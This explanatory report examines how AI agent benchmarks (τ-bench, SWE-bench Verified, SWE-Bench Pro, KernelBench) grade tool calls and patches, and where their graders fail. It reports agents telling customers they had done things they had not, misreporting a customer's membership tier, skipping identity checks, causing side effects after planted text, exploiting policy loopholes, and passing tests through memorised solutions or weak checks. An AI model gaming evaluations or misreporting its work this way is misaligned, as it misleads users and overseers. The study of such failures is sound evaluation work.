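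A stage also shows only where a failure appeared, not what caused it. Pass rates fell sharply with longer tool lists, which Garimella and colleagues attribute to the larger number of candidates. On Glaive, though, the overall single-attempt pass rate fell from 62% with 50 tools to 24% with 100, then stayed between 22% and 27% up to 3,000. On the other two datasets, the recorded prompts for lists of 100 or more tools averaged exactly 8,192 tokens, with no variation, which suggests that a length limit cut them off. If so, some models never received the description of the right tool, and their failures are weak evidence of how well they choose among many tools.

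Garimella and colleagues also let the models try again, up to 15 attempts, with no feedback except "No" after each failure. The share of calls that passed all three stages rose from 44% to 59%, but the F1 score against the reference answers rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. The models mostly got better at passing the grader without making many more of the right calls.

Other benchmarks that separate form from content show a similar gap. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants on spoken requests. In multi-turn English conversations, a system combining the speech recogniser Whisper with Llama 3.3 70B chose the right tool 97.7% of the time and produced a valid structure 93.4% of the time, but filled in the right values only 61.6% of the time. In tasks where one call depended on the result of another, the three figures were 82.5%, 42.5% and 10.0%.

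Wrong values are also the errors that graders and people disagree about most. For *PluginEval* (2026), three human reviewers checked a grader's diagnoses of failed calls. They all confirmed the 50 missed calls and the 50 unnecessary ones, but individually confirmed only 93, 92 and 88 of the 100 alleged errors in the arguments.

### A reasoning trace added afterwards

A format requirement can cover text as well as calls. One track of AISA-ArabicFC, a 2026 competition in Arabic function calling, required systems to supply some reasoning with each call. Function accuracy made up 30% of the score, exact match of the arguments 50%, and the share of responses that contained a reasoning trace 20%.

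*QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) describes an entry that came third on this track. After checking the model's call, the system replaced the model's reasoning with a short fixed Arabic sentence for the chosen function. Every response therefore contained a trace, which guaranteed the full 20%. The paper discloses this and adds that the score measures only whether a trace is present, not whether it is faithful.

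The model had learned to write reasoning before its calls, so it might have scored just as well without the replacement. The score would be the same in either case, and also if the reasoning were nonsense. The requirement made the system look slightly better. On the development set, the same calls scored 0.9345 on the track without reasoning and 0.9454 on the track with it.

The entry also shows that validation may find little to correct once a model has learned the format. Khairallah and Zubiaga's validator removed undeclared arguments and disallowed values, and replaced calls to unavailable functions with no call, but it didn't check types. It changed one of 545 responses. After validation, the system chose the wrong function once, but got the arguments wrong in 54 of the 500 cases that needed a call.

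### What a valid call establishes

Schema validation establishes that a tool call is well formed. A correctly written validator never passes a malformed call or rejects a well-formed one, and it takes almost no compute. It can also run before the tool does, which matters for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Schema validation guarantees only what the schema requires, so a stricter schema gives a stronger guarantee. The shop could generate a schema for each conversation that accepts only that customer's order numbers. A valid refund call would then establish that the agent hadn't refunded someone else's order.

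Schema validation can miss both false successes among the refund runs, C and D. Run C contains no tool call, so a grader that only checks whether every call is valid passes it. If the grader also requires at least one valid refund call, run C fails, but run D still passes because its refund of order 71 fits the schema. The schema that allows only the customer's own orders would catch run D's error if order 71 belongs to someone else, but not if the same customer placed both orders.

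Both runs fail a syntax-tree comparison because neither contains the accepted call for order 17. Run B, which skipped the identity check, fails only if the answer key includes that check. Run E, which also cancelled order 18, fails only if the grader counts extra calls as errors.

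## Comparing the end state: customer-service agents on τ-bench

A grader can run an agent's tool calls on a simulated database and compare the result with the database a correct run would produce, instead of comparing the calls themselves with an answer key. τ-bench, launched in June 2024, grades customer-service agents this way.

In each task, a second language model plays the customer. Its instructions describe what the customer wants, and the agent has to find this out by talking to the customer. The agent has a written policy, such as an airline's rules on cancellations, and tools that read or change a database of customers and their orders or reservations. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a run passes only if the final database is identical to the single outcome annotated for the task and the agent's messages contain any information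 the task requires. A substring search checks for this information.

An agent can look up orders in any sequence and recover from a failed call, and still pass the database comparison if the database ends up right. The comparison also does not use what the agent says about its own work, so it catches errors that a text check misses. All five refund runs end with the same message, but the comparison fails C, D and E, even though the calls in D and E can be well formed. In C the agent issued no refund, in D it refunded order 71, and in E it also cancelled order 18.

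*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to telecom support, where the customer also has to act. The simulated customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools that change its settings and 15 that read them. Each task combines small faults. For example, a setup function puts the phone in airplane mode, the solution is a call that turns airplane mode off, and an assertion checks at the end that the phone has service. A program generated 2,285 such tasks and confirmed that each problem persists until all the fixes are in place. The benchmark uses 114 of them.

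τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them. They are the database comparison, the search for required information, assertions about the final state, plain-language statements about the conversation, and a check that the transcript contains certain actions. In the 2025 version, the telecom tasks used only assertions about the final state.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

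Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. A do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

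We can infer little about the GPT-4o agent's abilities from its total, because its passes could all have come from tasks that required no change to the database, or all from tasks that did. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would distinguish these cases, but a pass on a no-change task would still be hard to interpret. The database would be identical whether the agent applied the right rule, refused for a wrong reason, or crashed before its first call.

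An agent can pass while deceiving the customer. If the shop's policy forbade a refund on order 17, run C would pass the database comparison because the agent issued no refund, even though it told the customer it had. A count of false success claims that covers only failed runs would omit run C.

Later versions fixed part of the problem. An agent that does nothing fails the solvable telecom tasks, because each starts with a fault that someone has to fix. *Tau3 Bench*, a third-party walk-through of the newer code, reports that the grader requires a transfer to a human when a telecom problem has no fix, so an agent that transferred every customer immediately might still pass those tasks. *τ³-Bench*, a 2026 announcement from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes corrected answers and tighter criteria in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It doesn't give a new score for a do-nothing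 agent, which would be a useful baseline and easy to measure.

### Right end state, wrong procedure

In run B the agent skipped the identity check, but the run still passes the database comparison unless the database records such checks. Two audits from 2026 searched the transcripts of passing runs for corrupt successes like this one.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks transcripts against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedure in 48 (83%) of 58 τ²-bench runs that received a perfect score.

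Much of this comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Sharma and colleagues recorded 723 violations for Claude, 449 of them of this rule, and report that Claude broke it in 128 of 140 runs. Only 82 runs lacked a perfect score, so on these figures at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs broke the rule. At most two of the 48 flagged runs were therefore flagged only for other reasons.

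Other violations are also mild. In 11 instances, Claude did a sum in its message instead of using the required calculator. It correctly added $248 and $259 in the example Sharma and colleagues give. In another run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, but AgentPex marked it down for not fetching the reservations again to confirm. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted for the task, not from the airline's policy.

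A few violations were serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without authenticating the customer, which is the fault in run B. That count covers all of o4-mini's runs, including those that failed.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, go further and void a pass if the agent breaks any of six conditions. The agent must

- act within the policy,
- describe the policy correctly,
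- report data as the tools returned it,
- do what it says it has done,
- respect the customer's stated wishes, and
- answer the customer's questions.

GPT-5 scores each condition 1 or 0 based on the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. The gated result is the original result multiplied by all six scores, so a single zero turns a pass into a fail. Three models attempted every τ-bench task four times.

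| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: original success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: success rate after voiding | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Retail: share of passes voided | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline: original success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: success rate after voiding | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Airline: share of passes voided | 27% | 38% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before the voiding and lower afterwards. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 passed on all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

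Cao and colleagues read all 131 voided airline passes and confirmed 124. Counting only these, corrupt successes made up about 25% of GPT-5's airline passes, 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's. But they did this exhaustive reading only for passes that the judge had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs, because the check would not reveal any leniency towards itself.

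The audit also defines corruption broadly. By Cao and colleagues' counts, only about 50 of the 131 cases involved an action or decision against the policy. Most of the others involved false statements to the customer, which can do harm but aren't skipped procedures like the one in run B.

In one case, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 fetched her profile, which listed a regular membership, but transferred her to a human with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because GPT-5 had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. A human who trusted the summary might have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe. In another case, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one left at 5 pm, when it left at 11 pm.

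Voiding passes treats a minor misstatement like an unauthorised payment, a weakness that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A clean run also has to pass all six checks. If each check wrongly fails 2% of clean runs, independently of the others, the gate voids 11% of clean passes (1 − 0.98⁶). The judge seems to have done better than that, since it wrongly voided only two of roughly 90 clean airline passes by GPT-5.

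### Changes outside the comparison

A grader that checks only part of the database can miss side effects. For example, an assertion that order 17 has been refunded passes run E even though the agent also cancelled order 18. The telecom tasks in the 2025 version of τ²-bench have this weakness. An agent could restore the customer's service, change an unrelated setting and still pass, unless one of the assertions covered that setting.

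Comparing the whole database has the opposite weakness, since it fails every valid solution that ends in a different state from the annotated one. A grader can combine the two methods by checking what must be true at the end, listing what the agent may change, and requiring everything else to match the starting database. For the refund task, order 17 must have its refund, and only that order and the payment log may differ from the start. This follows Zhu and colleagues' recommendations to accept every state that a successful run can reach and to check the parts of the state that should stay the same.

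Some benchmarks already check for side effects. In AppWorld, agents write programs that operate nine simulated apps, and *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) says the benchmark's tests cover both task completion and unintended changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) rates the side-effect checks in τ-bench and τ²-bench as only partial. Each task in that paper's own benchmark of business workflows specifies which side effects are forbidden.

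Even a comparison of the whole database misses effects outside it. For example, the false summary about the Gold member went to a human colleague and changed no record. The comparison also misses changes that the agent reverses before the task ends, like the temporary approvals on NFTBench.

How often agents cause side effects depends heavily on what they read while working. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on 618 AppWorld tasks. In the ordinary tasks, 1.5% of runs had an irreversible effect outside the task's scope. When Lia and Dipta planted text that suggested making a change in an app the task didn't require, the rate rose to 25.2%. A benchmark whose records contain only what the task needs will rarely provoke this behaviour.

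Lia and Dipta graded every run twice. AppWorld's evaluator decided whether it passed, and a separate program searched the databases, call log and messages for seven kinds of failure, so a run could pass and still have a recorded side effect. With the planted text, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 53.6%, a smaller change than the rise in side effects. AppWorld's checks for unintended changes may still have caught most of the additional runs with side effects, but averages over 16 models can't confirm it. About 30% of runs failed even without the planted text, so if the evaluator had failed every additional run with a side effect, the pass rate would have fallen by about 16 points, which matches the actual drop.

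### Good runs that fail

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task about booking a flight because its solution didn't match the answer key. The model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

Whether this was a false fail depends on the success criterion. If the agent's job is to get the customer the best result the policy's wording allows, it succeeded and the answer key was incomplete. If the agent also has to respect the policy's evident purpose, the airline could reasonably call the run a failure. We can't tell which criterion applies from the annotated database, since it only records the outcome the task's designer had in mind.

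Cao and colleagues describe a run that passed only because it ended too soon. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent refused and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and passed because the database was unchanged. With one more turn, the agent would have made the booking, which the policy allowed, and failed the database check. It would still have satisfied the task's plain-language statements, which required only that it neither cancel nor change the old reservation.

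Some answer keys were wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. The faults include wrong passenger details, values of the wrong type, and keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. With a key of that last kind, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Princeton also offers a cleaned set of the other 26 tasks.

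Small errors in an answer key matter because one wrong change to the database usually fails a run. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment lowered the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. Sierra credits many of its corrections to an audit by Amazon, and others to contributors including Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used the corrected release, reports more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. Scores from before and after these fixes are therefore not directly comparable.

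The simulated customer can also make a good agent fail, for instance by giving it wrong details. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. In their telecom tasks, where the phone's tools and settings constrain what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

A state check can also break when someone outside the test can change the state being checked. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and many of its browser checks look for particular elements in the code of live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered the measured success rate of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise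 have completed all 13 tasks, and the figure is safer to treat as an upper limit. τ-bench avoids this problem because only the participants in a run can change its simulated database.

### Grading the path or the result

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, to avoid penalizing solutions that the designers didn't foresee. Grading only the end state can still penalize such solutions, as it did with Opus 4.5's loophole.

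Cao and colleagues argue that companies handling payments and personal data must reject some completed tasks because of how the agent completed them. Both sides have a point, but they are mostly discussing different kinds of step. Some steps are in a reference solution only because its designer happened to solve the task that way, while others are conditions that the policy places on an action.

| Step | Where it comes from | Should a run fail without it? |
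|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before a refund | The shop's rules | Yes |
| Look up an order before refunding it | A reference solution | No, if the agent already has the details it needs |
| Fetch reservations again after cancelling | A plan predicted by AgentPex | No, unless the policy requires it |
| Use the calculator for sums | The agent's instructions | Unclear when the sum is right |
| Keep messages and tool calls separate | The agent's instructions | Yes if the rule is binding, though breaking it may do no harm |

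To enforce the identity check, a grader can search the transcript for refund calls and fail the run if any of them came before a successful check of the same customer. Run B then fails and run A passes. Unexpected solutions also pass if they include the check. The action check in τ²-bench instead looks for every action in the reference solution. That is reasonable if all of those actions are required, but it wrongly fails some runs if any are optional.

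Anthropic's sketch of a refund grader also includes the identity check, so its engineers accept some checks on the steps an agent takes. But the sketch lists the required calls and doesn't specify whether their order matters. If order doesn't matter, an agent that issues the refund before checking the customer's identity would pass.

The calculator rule is harder to classify. The instructions require the tool, but an agent that adds two prices correctly without it has done the customer no harm. Sharma and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that developers mark which instructions are binding and which are advice. Otherwise, an auditor has to guess, and the result can depend on that guess. If the rule about separate messages is only advice, Claude's 58 perfect runs could include anywhere from almost no corrupt successes to 48, depending on how many of those runs also broke a binding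 rule.

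## Unit tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Two developers can fix the same bug with different code, so a grader can't judge a coding agent's work by comparing it with a single correct solution. Instead, graders run the code, mostly using unit tests, which are short programs that call part of the code with a chosen input and check the result.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known example. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that included new tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and its edits form a patch. The developers' own fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution.

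The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check that the problem is gone. Tests in the second group pass before and after the gold patch, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent's patch has to pass every test in both groups.

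Suppose a shop's refund function returns the price of one item, however many the customer bought. The developers fix it and add a test that checks that two $10 items give a refund of $20. An older test checks that one $10 item gives a refund of $10.

| The function returns | Two items give $20 (must start passing) | One item gives $10 (must keep passing) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price (the old code) | Fails | Passes | No |
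| Twice the price | Passes | Fails | No |
| The price for one item, otherwise twice the price | Passes | Passes | No |
| The price times the quantity | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The third version gives the wrong refund for three items, but neither test covers that case. A pass shows that the patched code gives the checked results on the tested inputs, provided that the tests behave the same way each time and the agent can't tamper with them. It doesn't show what the code does on other inputs, or anything the tests don't measure, such as whether another developer could understand the code. OpenAI therefore overstated what a pass shows when it wrote that if the first group of tests passes, "this means the edit solves the issue".

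### Wrong patches that pass

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The developers' test used only data in which both inputs had missing values. One agent's patch passed this test but crashed when only x had missing values.

To find such cases, the team had a language model write new tests, then ran them on both the gold patch and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that most developers report. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests were wrong.

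The harness also caused false passes. SWE-bench extracts test results from a log with regular expressions, which misread test entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, the harness recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. A corrected parser exposed 79 wrongly passed patches on SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched much harder, using GPT-5 to write tests for lines of code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the original tests, and added more tests to catch any that the new ones missed. The resulting tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, while the UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth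 place.

GPT-5's first set of tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Covering the lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, but targeting the faulty patches raised it to 251. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but a test can run a faulty line without checking what it does.

New tests can also be wrong. A manual inspection found that they were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded details specific to the gold patch. The team corrected these tests before producing the reported results. Even with those 53 tasks left out of the strengthening, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks whose new tests were too strict, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the final tests still reject.

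The paper's main example is a Django issue that asked for code to pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, but they passed because the original test used only the string "secret" as the password. The new test uses a password that isn't a string. Such passwords can break the code, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention them, so it is hard to say whether the agent patches should fail. That depends on whether a competent developer should have thought of the case.

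People don't always agree with models about whether a passing patch is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used models from two families to look for wrong patches among those that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. The study then turned the counterexamples that confirmed the errors into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the alleged false passes without knowing the models' verdicts. One considered ten of the patches incorrect, and the other considered twelve incorrect. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but some of the patches the models judged wrong may well be acceptable.

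Wrong patches can also do too much. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect were wrong because they introduced faulty changes in behaviour that the developers' fix did not make. These patches resemble run E, which made the right refund and then cancelled another order. The tests that must keep passing catch such damage only where the project already had a test for the affected behaviour.

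### Random inputs on KernelBench

A grader can try far more inputs if a program generates them, which is called fuzz testing. KernelBench uses it to grade kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The grader feeds random tensors (arrays of numbers) to both the agent's kernel and a reference version, then compares the outputs.

Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench's generator varied the numbers in the tensors but not their shapes or memory layout. A kernel written for one shape might read past the end of a smaller tensor or ignore part of a larger one. Similarly, a computer can store the same table row by row or column by column, and a kernel that assumes the wrong order will read the wrong numbers. Testing more random values in one shape and layout would not reveal either fault. When they re-examined a published set of kernels, they found that the benchmark had overstated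 the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The error could be smaller for kernels from an agent that handles shapes more carefully.

The input values can also be uninformative. The function relu returns zero for a negative number and leaves a positive number unchanged. If every random input is negative, a kernel that always returns zero will pass every test. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend generating inputs that affect the output and testing different data types, layouts and edge cases.

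### What maintainers would accept

A patch that behaves correctly on every input may still be unusable. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they also care about style, documentation and whether the code will be easy to change later.

METR's *Research Update* is an early comparison of test results with human review, from an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the developers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable.

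In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four actual maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and nobody told them which patches came from AI. They could accept each patch or request changes. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

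The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged into the project. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. This is the earlier correction for grader errors, assuming that maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches and never accept a bad one. It also assumes that they are equally strict with human and AI patches. The human patches had an advantage, since a maintainer might recognise code already in the project.

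After this adjustment, the share of runs that maintainers would accept was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of runs passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23% of runs before the adjustment and 33% after it. The adjusted figures imply that maintainers would reject about two in five passing patches, somewhat fewer than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

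The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- it did not properly resolve the issue,
- it broke other code, or
- its code quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but many more of its patches fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

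The 24-point gap is therefore not the tests' false-pass rate. A patch that fixes the bug in ugly code is a false pass only if the task is to produce something a maintainer would merge, rather than just to fix the bug. Patches with rejections of the first two kinds are false passes under either criterion.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and the maintainers had to review old issues without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has since had several successors. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but it calls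 this evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

### Correct patches that fail

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, so a test can depend, without anyone noticing, on their function names or the wording of their error messages. An agent that solves the same problem with different names or wording then fails.

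OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 largely to remove such tasks. In one of them, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing their fix, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

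For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening removed impossible tasks.

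The screening still missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
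|---|---|
| The tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the first fault. The issue asked for type hints in the diagrams that one of pylint's programs produces. The developers' solution included a new function called get_annotation, and their test file imports that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. An agent that puts the same logic in a function with a different name, or adds it to an existing function, gets an import error before any check of the diagrams runs.

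The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics library, check for fixes the agent wasn't asked to make. The developers' pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one. OpenAI reports that models often fix that issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so little room was left to measure progress. The real maximum could be higher, because an agent might guess a required detail. It could also be lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks and some of those might be flawed too.

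### Memorised solutions

Some models did pass tests that looked almost impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only that isn't in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

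SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, whose later versions contain the solutions. A model trained on those versions has had access to information that the task description leaves out. If the description allows twenty reasonable names for a function but the tests accept only one, an agent that has memorized the project will pick the right name, while even a very good agent working only from the description will usually fail.

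To test how much models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could change its approach after each answer, while a separate judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some solutions. Gemini reproduced the problem and the gold patch for one Django task, including the line numbers, when given the task's number but none of its text.

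This shows that the models could recall some solutions under determined questioning, but not how many they use in an ordinary run or how many points recall adds to their scores. The effect could be large. If two agents program equally well but one remembers the hidden details of half of the 82 faulty tasks, that agent could gain 41 passes and score 8.2 points higher.

Memorization also matters when the tests are fair. If an agent recalls the gold patch for a well-specified bug, the patch does fix the bug, so the pass is correct and outcome validity holds. But task validity fails, because the agent could complete the task without being able to work out the solution. Evaluators need tasks whose solutions the model hasn't seen, since better tests can't fix this problem.

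### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its reference solutions change, on average, 107 lines across four files. When OpenAI questioned models, it found less memorisation of SWE-Bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution from SWE-Bench Pro.

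OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Agents that could run the tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so any broken tasks among them would raise the figure.

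Two of the four main kinds of fault also appeared in the first audit: tests that are too strict, and descriptions that leave out what the tests require. The third is a description that points the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth is a test suite that checks too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this fourth fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

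A model can therefore pass a broken task. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least 10% of all tasks are both broken and passed. Weak tests could account for many of these, and lucky guesses or memorization for others. Broken tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it, and these errors need not cancel.

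A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### One in 27 or three in five?

METR's study with maintainers seems to contradict the first of these audits, in which OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed. The study assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

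| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | 31 failed patches from a pilot and a later check | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently |
| What it asked | Would a maintainer merge this patch? | Does the task have a fault that makes it very hard or impossible? |
| Result | Yes for 1 of 27 issues | Yes for 82 of 138 tasks |

Most of the difference probably comes from selection. Tests that reject correct patches make even a strong model fail repeatedly, so the tasks it keeps failing will include many with unfair tests. METR's patches came from several models, including much weaker ones, which often fail because their patches are wrong.

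OpenAI's 2026 audit and METR's study also measured different things. A task can have an unfair test even if the patch that failed it is wrong. Maintainers could reject a working patch for its style, and they rejected 32% of the human-written patches. METR's patches came from only three projects, and none of the unfair tests described in OpenAI's audit is from those projects.

Finally, the rate of one in 27 comes from a small sample. Even if METR had picked the issues at random, which it didn't, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 19%. The result gives reasonable support to METR's main finding, which barely changed when METR corrected for false fails at this rate. It is weak evidence that the benchmark's tests are fair, and OpenAI's audit is better evidence that many of them aren't.

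### Grading whether a patch is mergeable

One response to these problems is to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria that a patch must meet before they would merge it.

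| Question | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch work? | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's function names and wording |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | They must fail on the old code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on the files and the number of lines, sometimes with a model's review |
| Does it build, follow the style rules and leave the rest working? | The project's own commands |
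| Is it good code? | A model reviews the patch against a written criterion |

Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Adapting the tests would let a correct patch pass in the pylint task, since the model could change the imported name to the one the agent chose. But a model that edits tests can also change them so that an incorrect patch passes. A test that always fails would satisfy the check on the agent's own tests, so the grader also needs to run those tests on the new code and confirm that they pass.

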